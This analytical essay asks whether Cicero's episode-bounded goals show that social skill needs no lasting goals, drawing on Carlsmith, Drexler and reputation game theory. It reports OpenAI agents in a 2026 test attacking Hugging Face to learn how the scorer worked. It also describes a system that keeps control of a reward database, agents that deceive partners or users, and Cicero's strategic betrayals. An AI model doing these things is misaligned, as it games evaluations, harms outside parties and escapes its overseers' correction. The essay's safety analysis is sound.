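Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which policy gradients, a standard training method, taught simple agents to take the point, as one would expect if each day were a separate episode. But another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away about 90% of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future days.

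Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that have accompanied each action. An agent that usually gives has usually also received 10 points from the day before. Its average for giving therefore includes the points from earlier gifts, which makes giving look better than it is for that day alone.

Selection among trained systems can have a similar effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice earlier games to improve their chances in the last, this procedure would favour those that did.

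In Cicero's self-play, only the networks carried over from one game to the next, and the training targets did not reward improving or protecting future versions of them. Meta's researchers also selected among designs based on how well they played, but Carlsmith thinks selection by researchers is generally too weak, compared with training, to matter much here.

Even when training rewards only short-term results, the system might learn a longer-term goal. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could earn the same reward whether its goal was "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "get gold coins over all time", and training might produce the second goal. Xu and Hubinger likewise distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition.

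Carlsmith says a model's goals might extend past the end of its task because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may still "care" whether a problem gets solved after the five minutes are up. But he also notes that training penalises a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would earn no reward, and training would discourage that behaviour.

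This uncertainty matters much less for Cicero than for a general language model. Cicero's developers wrote the formula that chooses its moves, and training only supplied the numbers that go into it. A language model that plays Diplomacy by itself has no such formula, so researchers would have to infer from its behaviour whether its goals end with the game. Its messages, such as o3's promise to Turkey about future games, are poor evidence of this.

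### Some hard cases

An agent can read the logs of past games and still try only to maximise its score in the current one. If it finds that the player controlling Germany broke seven of ten earlier agreements, it might turn down that player's offer. The agent is still episode-bounded, because it uses the logs only to predict what will help its score in this game. It would not be episode-bounded if it gave up points just to punish that player for an old betrayal, because it would then be acting on a goal carried over from an earlier game.

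If the opponents also have logs of earlier games, an episode-bounded agent would suffer for its past betrayals, although it gave no weight to this consequence when it committed them. After enough games, nobody might trust it, and it would still have reason to repair its reputation only as far as being trusted helped in the current game.

The definition has to name the episode because a player's goal can span several games, such as winning a tournament. Cicero won a tournament that counted only each participant's best three games out of up to six. Suppose a cautious style scores 25% in every game, while a risky style scores 50% half the time and nothing otherwise. Both average 25% per game, but over six games, the best three would average 25% for the cautious player and about 42% for the risky one. Someone trying to win the tournament should therefore gamble, but Cicero's planner would rate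 the two styles equally because it had no goal of winning the tournament.

The player seeking the title is not episode-bounded if an episode is a game, but may be if an episode is a season. One could call almost any system episode-bounded by making the episode long enough. An AI system that maximises a company's profit over the next year has a year to deceive people, build up influence and resist correction. Carlsmith warns that the longer the episode is, the less reassuring it is that a system's goals stop at the end of it.

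Having goals that end with a game or test also doesn't limit the means a system uses to reach them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents recognised that this was outside their task, and some risked their own results to gather information for the group. Wanting a high score on a single test could explain most of this, though not an agent's willingness to risk its own score for others. A system can do damage far outside a test, and long after it, even if it gives no weight to what happens once the test is over.

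The time limit can fail if developers define the score carelessly. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose goal is that no one ever edits the reward recorded for its work. The work may take ten minutes, but someone could edit the record years later, so the system has a reason to keep control of the database indefinitely. A Diplomacy agent whose goal was to stay at the top of the league table would have the same incentive. Cicero's planner did not, because it used only an estimate of the score at the end of the game, not the league's record.

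### Why trust can pay in a game that ends

An episode-bounded player can still have good reasons to keep an alliance. Suppose England has left a supply centre undefended for one turn, and France could take it for a gain of 0.06, or six percentage points of the final score. The attack would end an alliance that gains France 0.02 per turn. If *n* turns of the alliance remain, loyalty is worth more than betrayal when

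0.02 × *n* > 0.06

which means that loyalty pays while more than three turns remain. With three turns left, the two choices are equally good, and after that France should attack. France needs no affection for England to work this out, and no interest in what England will think of it after the game.

If the alliance also has a 20% chance each turn of collapsing for other reasons before France gains anything more from it, loyalty is the better choice only if at least seven turns remain. At 25%, no game would be long enough. A player who thinks only about the current game will therefore be more loyal to an ally who seems dependable, which gives the ally a reason to seem dependable.

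In Diplomacy, the other five players also see the attack on the board, so France may lose the cooperation of a neighbour who had nothing to do with the alliance. DeepMind's researchers tuned their Learned Deviator to wait until such losses hardly mattered.

### The last-round problem

The example assumed that France had only one chance to attack. If England's centre stays exposed, France does better to keep the benefits of the alliance until the last turn and attack then, when England can no longer respond. But if England expects this, it has no reason to be loyal on the turn before. France can foresee that too, and should attack a turn earlier still. If both players follow this reasoning back to the first turn, they never form an alliance.

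Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain how cooperation can still be rational. In the game they study, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets, say, 1.5 points and the other loses 1. If each player is certain that the other is rational and self-interested, the backward reasoning applies and both defect in every round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for some time and end up with more points.

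Kreps and colleagues show that a little doubt about the other player can be enough to support cooperation. Suppose Germany thinks there is a 10% chance that France plays *tit for tat*, meaning that France starts by cooperating and then copies whatever Germany did in the previous round. In fact, France is an ordinary self-interested player. With *n* rounds to go, the argument runs as follows:

1. If France defects while Germany is cooperating, Germany learns that France isn't playing tit for tat. Both players then defect for the rest of the game, so France gets at most 1.5 more points.
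2. Germany can cooperate until France defects and then defect for good. This earns *n* points if France really plays tit for tat and loses at most 1 point otherwise, so Germany can expect at least 0.1 × *n* − 1.
3. By acting like a tit-for-tat player, France earns nearly as much as Germany does. Allowing for the worst case at each step, this gives France at least 0.1 × (*n* − 2) − 5.5 points.
4. This is more than 1.5 when *n* is greater than 72. Until then, France does better to keep up the act.

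The number 72 doesn't depend on the length of the game. In a 1,000-round game, the two players would cooperate for more than 900 rounds, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. France's reputation is valuable to it only because of the points it can still win in this game.

Even if Germany knows that France isn't a tit-for-tat player, France may not be sure that Germany knows. France then has a reason to keep pretending, and Germany has a reason to act as if it were fooled. The backward reasoning requires both players to know that France is self-interested, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

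The kind of doubt the players have matters. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other may simply enjoy mutual cooperation. In that case, cooperation until the last few rounds is possible only if both players have this suspicion. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because each will cooperate only if they expect the other to.

Experiments give the theory some support. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) varied whether people could build a reputation and how likely they thought it was that their opponent was altruistic or irrational, and reports that their responses strongly supported the prediction. Doubt about when the game will end can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that it is enough for the number of rounds to be even slightly short of common knowledge. Such doubt probably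 mattered less in Cicero's league, where games had a fixed final year, although an outright win could end one early.

A game of sixteen turns is much too short for the guarantee in the example. With those payoffs, the formula ensures cooperation in even the first round only if Germany thinks it more than about 54% likely that France plays tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bound is loose, so cooperation may well occur in shorter games, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Diplomacy also differs from their model because it has seven players and a betrayal can leave the victim too weak to retaliate.

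Cicero's planner didn't calculate how its own loyalty this turn would change what others believed about it. In Kreps and colleagues' model, Germany becomes more or less confident in France as the game goes on, and France knows this when it decides whether to defect. DiL-piKL also allows for different types of player, but Brown and colleagues gave its six basic anchor strengths equal weight every time the planner ran, regardless of how an opponent had behaved.

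## Does Cicero show that social skill can do without lasting goals?

Cicero won help from people even though its planner gave no weight to anything after the current game. This bears on a debate about AI safety. Some researchers expect the most capable AI systems to be general agents that pursue broad goals in the world over long periods. Others think that systems with limited tasks could do the same work with less danger. Negotiation is a difficult case for such limited systems, because people often decide whether to deal with each other based on what they expect from each other later.

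### Services instead of general agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can get what they would want from a general agent without building one. He proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a spacecraft. Some would develop new services on request, so the collection could learn to do anything a general agent could.

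People value AI for what it does, so Drexler concludes that general agents that rewrite themselves offer "no compelling value". He thinks even economic and military competition don't in themselves require such agents.

Drexler uses medical research as one example. Some researchers worry that a powerful agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that medical research consists of many different tasks, such as modelling biological systems, running experiments and comparing proposals. Separate systems could do these while doctors, regulators and research managers kept control of the decisions that need human judgement.

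He also argues that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the narrower it becomes, because any effort spent on other things is wasted. He writes that optimised parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Cicero fits this description quite well, since planning for its next game would have used computing time without raising its score in the current one.

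The obvious objection is that people compete with one another. A hospital can get a diagnosis from a service, but an investor who wants to outdo other investors has no fixed task to hand over, because what helps depends on what rivals do. An agent told simply to make as much money as possible could look for opportunities anywhere, cultivate useful partners and stick to a plan for years. It might also react faster than separate services that have to consult people.

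Drexler answers by separating tactics from strategy. He accepts that people will hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. In strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can offer people excellent options instead. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although that strategy allows for immediate retaliation. Even a leader in a hurry could pick by instinct from a short list of good options.

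This answer is about what people have reason to build, and they may build something else. Drexler himself thinks somebody will probably create general agents unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. He also says agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would pose particularly difficult problems.

Tactics and strategy are hard to separate in negotiation. In a five-minute turn of Diplomacy, a player may have to decide whether to end an alliance that has lasted most of the game. A human supervisor could perhaps make that one decision each turn and leave the rest to Cicero. But a company running thousands of negotiations at once couldn't supervise them all so closely. If a good negotiator needs lasting goals of its own, such a company would have a strong reason to build a system that has them.

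### The argument from Cicero

Cicero seems to show that a good negotiator doesn't need them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Doing well at full-press Diplomacy with people takes social skill.
2. Cicero did well at it, so Cicero had this skill.
3. Nothing in Cicero's objective reached past the end of one game.
4. Social skill can therefore exist in a system without lasting goals.
5. Negotiation outside games may therefore not need lasting goals either.

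This is a reconstruction. Drexler wrote three years before Cicero appeared, and Bakhtin and colleagues present Cicero as an advance in cooperation between people and machines but draw no conclusions about lasting goals.

The claim about Cicero's objective is the most certain part of the argument, because its developers wrote the formula that chooses its moves. The rest of the argument depends on what "social skill" means here and on how closely the league resembled other negotiations.

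### How much social skill the league required

Bakhtin and colleagues write that success in Diplomacy requires players to build trust in a setting that encourages them to trust nobody. That describes the game fairly in general, but blitz games leave little time to build trust. Cicero sent and received 292 messages in an average game. Over sixteen turns and six conversations, that comes to about three messages per conversation per turn, of which Cicero wrote one or two.

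Three messages are enough to ask for support, get a yes and say thanks, but hardly enough to find out what a neighbour fears or to win back someone who feels cheated. Some conversations must have been longer than this average, but the format clearly favoured players who could make simple arrangements quickly.

Doubling the negotiation time doesn't seem to have changed this much. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Assuming every game lasted the usual fourteen turns, Cicero wrote about 2.4 messages to each other player per turn, while humans wrote about 1.3. The humans knew that many of their partners were programs, which may have made them write less. The researchers also suspect that the number of messages overwhelmed inexperienced players in the early turns, and that fifteen minutes might have led to better conversations.

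Diplomacy players also find out unusually soon whether someone kept a promise. If Austria promises to support Italy into Greece, Italy will know within minutes whether Austria did. Players in the league could therefore test a new ally with a small request. A builder's promise about the foundations of a house, by contrast, may go untested for decades. When people can't check a promise for a long time, they have to rely more on the other person's character, reputation or legal obligations.

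Still, quick deals take some social skill. A player has to work out which of six strangers are likely to do as they say, propose something that suits both sides, and avoid giving offence. The league is reasonable evidence about this kind of cooperation, which people often need outside games too, but it is much weaker evidence about trust that builds up slowly.

### Planned and unplanned trust

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's communication as more "transactional" than that of top human players, who are known for building alliances. They suggest that a system that had truly mastered Diplomacy would keep its words consistent with its actions. It could also discuss alliances and long-term strategy as well as moves, and use conversation to persuade, deceive and negotiate. By this standard, Cicero had only part of the skill, because it was good at arranging moves but persuaded people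 only about half as often as other people did.

Cicero's trust-building was also largely unplanned. Its planner compared orders for the current turn, and most of its friendly remarks came from a model that imitated human messages. These remarks could still help Cicero, just as good manners help people who rarely calculate the benefit of each polite remark.

But someone who thinks social skill requires lasting goals probably has deliberate trust-building in mind, such as doing a favour now to get help much later. If Cicero didn't do this, its success can't show that a system without lasting goals could build trust this way.

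Planning ahead within a game doesn't require a goal that outlasts the game. Suppose Italy helps Austria in 1902 in the hope of getting help in 1905. Italy has to think three game years ahead, but it can do so only to improve its score in 1908. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Cicero might use dialogue more strategically if it modelled how its messages affect relationships over the whole game. Cicero would then plan further ahead with the same objective.

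DeepMind's Learned Deviator came close to this. It kept nearly all of its contracts for the sake of the current game. But these were formal contracts with other programs, so nobody has shown this in ordinary conversation with people. Still, there is no obvious reason an objective that ends with the game would prevent it.

### Habits from people who would play again

Another objection is that Cicero got its social skill from people who had lasting goals. Its dialogue model learned from 12.9 million messages, and many of the people who wrote them must have played before and expected to play again. They may have apologised, kept small promises or warned a neighbour of danger partly so that others would think well of them in later games.

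Traces of those other games turned up in the model's messages, which sometimes mentioned earlier or future games that didn't exist. Cicero's filters therefore blocked phrases such as "previous game". Brown and colleagues compiled the block list from self-play messages that annotators had marked as baseless.

Blocking a phrase stops Cicero from mentioning an earlier game, but it doesn't remove habits that people formed because they played many games. The researchers also set the model to write like the top fifth of players by rating, who had presumably had more opportunity than most to learn the value of a good reputation. On this view, lasting goals had shaped people's habits before Cicero's training began, and Cicero shows only that a machine can copy them.

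The reply is that the origin of a habit is separate from what a system now pursues. An actor can learn a salesman's patter without wanting the commission. When the dialogue model wrote about a previous game, it was producing a likely sentence, which gave Cicero no stake in the next game. The argument is about what a system needs for social skill, and Cicero had some of that skill while pursuing nothing beyond the current game.

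This reply works best for Cicero's moves. On the last turn of 1908, nobody has anything left to gain from an ally. In a game where the seven players hold 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, Cicero might have 8 and its ally 6. If Cicero could certainly take one centre from that ally, doing so would raise its share of the score from 23.7% to 29.3%.

Suppose also that people in this position spare their ally 90% of the time, perhaps because they expect to meet again. Cicero's anchor policy would reflect this habit, but at an anchor strength of 0.003, it would offset only 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.7 percentage points, of the attack's advantage. The attack gains 5.6 points, so Cicero attacks. People's concern for later games would have very little effect on its choice.

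Cicero uses higher anchor strengths to predict other players' moves than to choose its own. If a person had the same opportunity to attack, Cicero would predict about a 39% chance that they would hold back. It can therefore predict more restraint from others than it would show itself.

This makes the objection stronger than the reply suggests. Cicero may have done well partly because it played with people whose lasting concerns made them more reliable than the current game required. If every player were like Cicero, it might have less of this reliability to benefit from. On the other hand, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran games that included many copies of Cicero, and their detector flagged fewer broken commitments per message between copies than between any other pairs. But the copies had all learned from the same human messages, and the detector was unreliable.

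Training a system without human data wouldn't settle the matter, because a system would never learn English through self-play alone. The records of human games might help. They evidently include both anonymous and non-anonymous games, since Brown and colleagues told the dialogue model which kind each game was. Researchers could compare how often people kept their promises in each kind. If the rates were similar, reputation among Diplomacy players would probably not be the main source of these habits. People would still have brought habits from the rest of their lives, where they do have reputations.

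### What hidden names removed

The league hid usernames during games, so players whom Cicero betrayed could not easily recognise it in the next game. Cicero could therefore break promises without its victims holding it responsible later.

However, hidden names also kept people who had been honest for years from using that record to win allies. The league removed most of the practical advantage that people get from caring about their reputation, so Cicero's good results there can't show how it would do where that advantage exists.

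Outside games, negotiators usually deal with each other more than once. Suppliers deal with the same customers for years, and unions meet the same employers each time a wage agreement runs out. They also know who they are dealing with. An AI negotiator might even have to disclose that it is an AI. Brown and colleagues mention rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one possible safeguard against manipulation.

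Hiding names may not work for long anyway. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had players guess which powers Cicero controlled, even people who had never played against it reached an average F-score of 0.77 by the end of a game, and people who had played against it before did better. So a type of system can gain a reputation even when nobody can identify individual players. If all copies behave alike, players who see one break a promise have reason to distrust the others.

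A reputation for not holding grudges could hurt a player. People lied to Cicero more than to each other, and the researchers think this was because they expected it not to hold grudges, though nobody measured what the players believed. If they are right, people noticed that Cicero would not punish them for past wrongs and took advantage of it.

A bounded system could partly solve this problem by checking records of its past dealings and avoiding known liars, purely to protect its score in the current game. To the liars, this would look much like a grudge and would have a similar effect, because they would lose the system's cooperation in later games even though its goals don't extend beyond the current one.

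### Promises from a system with no future

A system can use records to judge whether it can trust its partners, but those records don't give the partners a reason to trust the system. This matters whenever one side has to act first, as when a customer pays in advance or a union ends a strike before the employer makes the promised changes.

Suppose an AI system negotiates and manages contracts for a supplier of machine parts. Honest delivery earns 10 per contract. Cheating earns 40 once, after which the customer leaves. As long as the supplier is honest, each contract has a 90% chance of leading to another. The expected number of further contracts is then

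0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

so the customer's future business is worth 90. Cheating gains 30 now and loses 90 later, which makes it a bad choice for any supplier who cares about later contracts. But if the developers score the system on each contract separately, the loss of 90 doesn't count and the system cheats.

A customer who understands this will not rely on the system's word. A long record of honest contracts would not be completely reassuring either, since the system might have honored them only because cheating had never been profitable before. Giving the system access to the same record changes nothing, because it still gains 30 by cheating.

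The supplier could solve the problem without giving the system a lasting goal. For example, it could place a deposit of more than 30 with a third party, who would give it to the customer if the supplier cheated. Cheating would then leave the system worse off within the current contract. A court that reliably awards damages would have the same effect.

The supplier's managers could also subtract 90 from the system's score whenever it breaks a promise. The system would then treat customers much as a supplier with long-term interests would, although its own objective would still end with the contract. Or they could forbid it to break promises. Cicero's developers could have done this by storing its promises and removing conflicting orders from its candidate moves. Cicero would have missed some advantageous betrayals, but other players might have learned that they could rely on it.

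These safeguards are only useful if the customer believes in them. A customer can check a deposit fairly easily, but not a penalty inside the supplier's software. For that, the customer has to trust the company, and the main reason to do so is that the company wants to stay in business. So the people who use the system still have lasting goals.

This would not trouble Drexler, who expects people to choose the strategy while AI systems carry out tasks. But it means the argument about Cicero shows, at most, that the system doing the talking may not need lasting goals of its own. The argument gives no reason to think that negotiation could work if nobody involved cared about the future.

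Setting the right penalty is also hard. If the managers subtracted only 20 for a broken promise, the system would still cheat. A large contract may contain hundreds of promises, some of them vague, and delivering a day late is much less serious than selling faulty brakes. The managers can't set a penalty for each promise by hand, so they might train a model to estimate how much future business each possible action would gain or lose.

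If the managers added that estimate to the system's score, the score would cover later contracts, so the system would no longer be limited to the current one. The supplier would have got there through a series of sensible improvements, without deciding to build an agent with long-term goals. Drexler acknowledges that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and negotiation seems to be an area where developers could easily move from one to the other.

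### Competing with agents that plan across many dealings

Cicero is a plausible example of social skill without lasting goals in short dealings between strangers, and one example is enough to show that such skill is possible. Whether such systems could compete with agents that plan across many dealings is a separate question.

Drexler makes a similar distinction when he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of "superpowers", which include social manipulation. An AI system has a superpower only if it far exceeds everyone else's ability, so at most one system can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards, regardless of what rivals can do. A bounded negotiator might be far better than today's best human negotiators and still lose business to a competitor that planned further ahead.

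Planning further ahead could be a substantial advantage. Suppose two AI negotiators each expect twenty contracts with a customer, and an ordinary contract earns 10. A negotiator that accepts only 5 on each of the first three can win the customer's trust and earn 14 on each of the other seventeen. A negotiator scored on one contract at a time would never accept the lower price, so it earns 200 in total. One scored on all twenty would accept it and earn 3 × 5 + 17 × 14, or 253, about a quarter more.

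A manager could close this gap by ordering the bounded system to offer the discount. This is Drexler's division of labour, and it should work well when the opportunity is as clear as in this example, but less well when the opportunity comes up during a conversation or involves several partners. Negotiators might concede a small point today because the other side could introduce them to a valuable customer next year. A manager who saw only a summary of the conversation might never learn of the opportunity.

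Still, partners have some reason to prefer a bounded system. An agent that plans across twenty contracts might behave perfectly in nineteen so that the customer drops its guard before the last and largest. A system scored on one contract at a time has no reason to do this, because gains on later contracts don't count toward its score on the current one. It may cheat on any single contract, but a large enough deposit protects the customer. An agent with longer plans might accept losing a deposit if that helped it elsewhere.

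A negotiating agent with long-term goals could also deceive its own users. Drexler argues that giving AI systems increasing high-level control would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior decision-makers will probably choose to keep their authority. This seems plausible for governments and large companies, but less so for a small firm losing customers to a rival's autonomous agent, because the firm may notice the lost sales long before any danger.

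Cicero's games can't show which of these effects would be larger. Its human opponents had lives and reputations outside the game, but the league largely prevented them from using these. The 24 games in which people knew an AI was playing were closer to ordinary dealings, and some people played in more than one, but each game was still a separate contest.

A league with permanent public names would be a better test, especially if it ranked players by their total score over a long season. Researchers could enter two versions of the same system, both with full records of earlier games. One would try to maximise its score in each game, and the other its total for the season. Any difference in their results would show fairly directly how much lasting goals help. A third version, scored on single games but with a human-set penalty for breaking promises, would show how much of that difference human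 supervision can make up.
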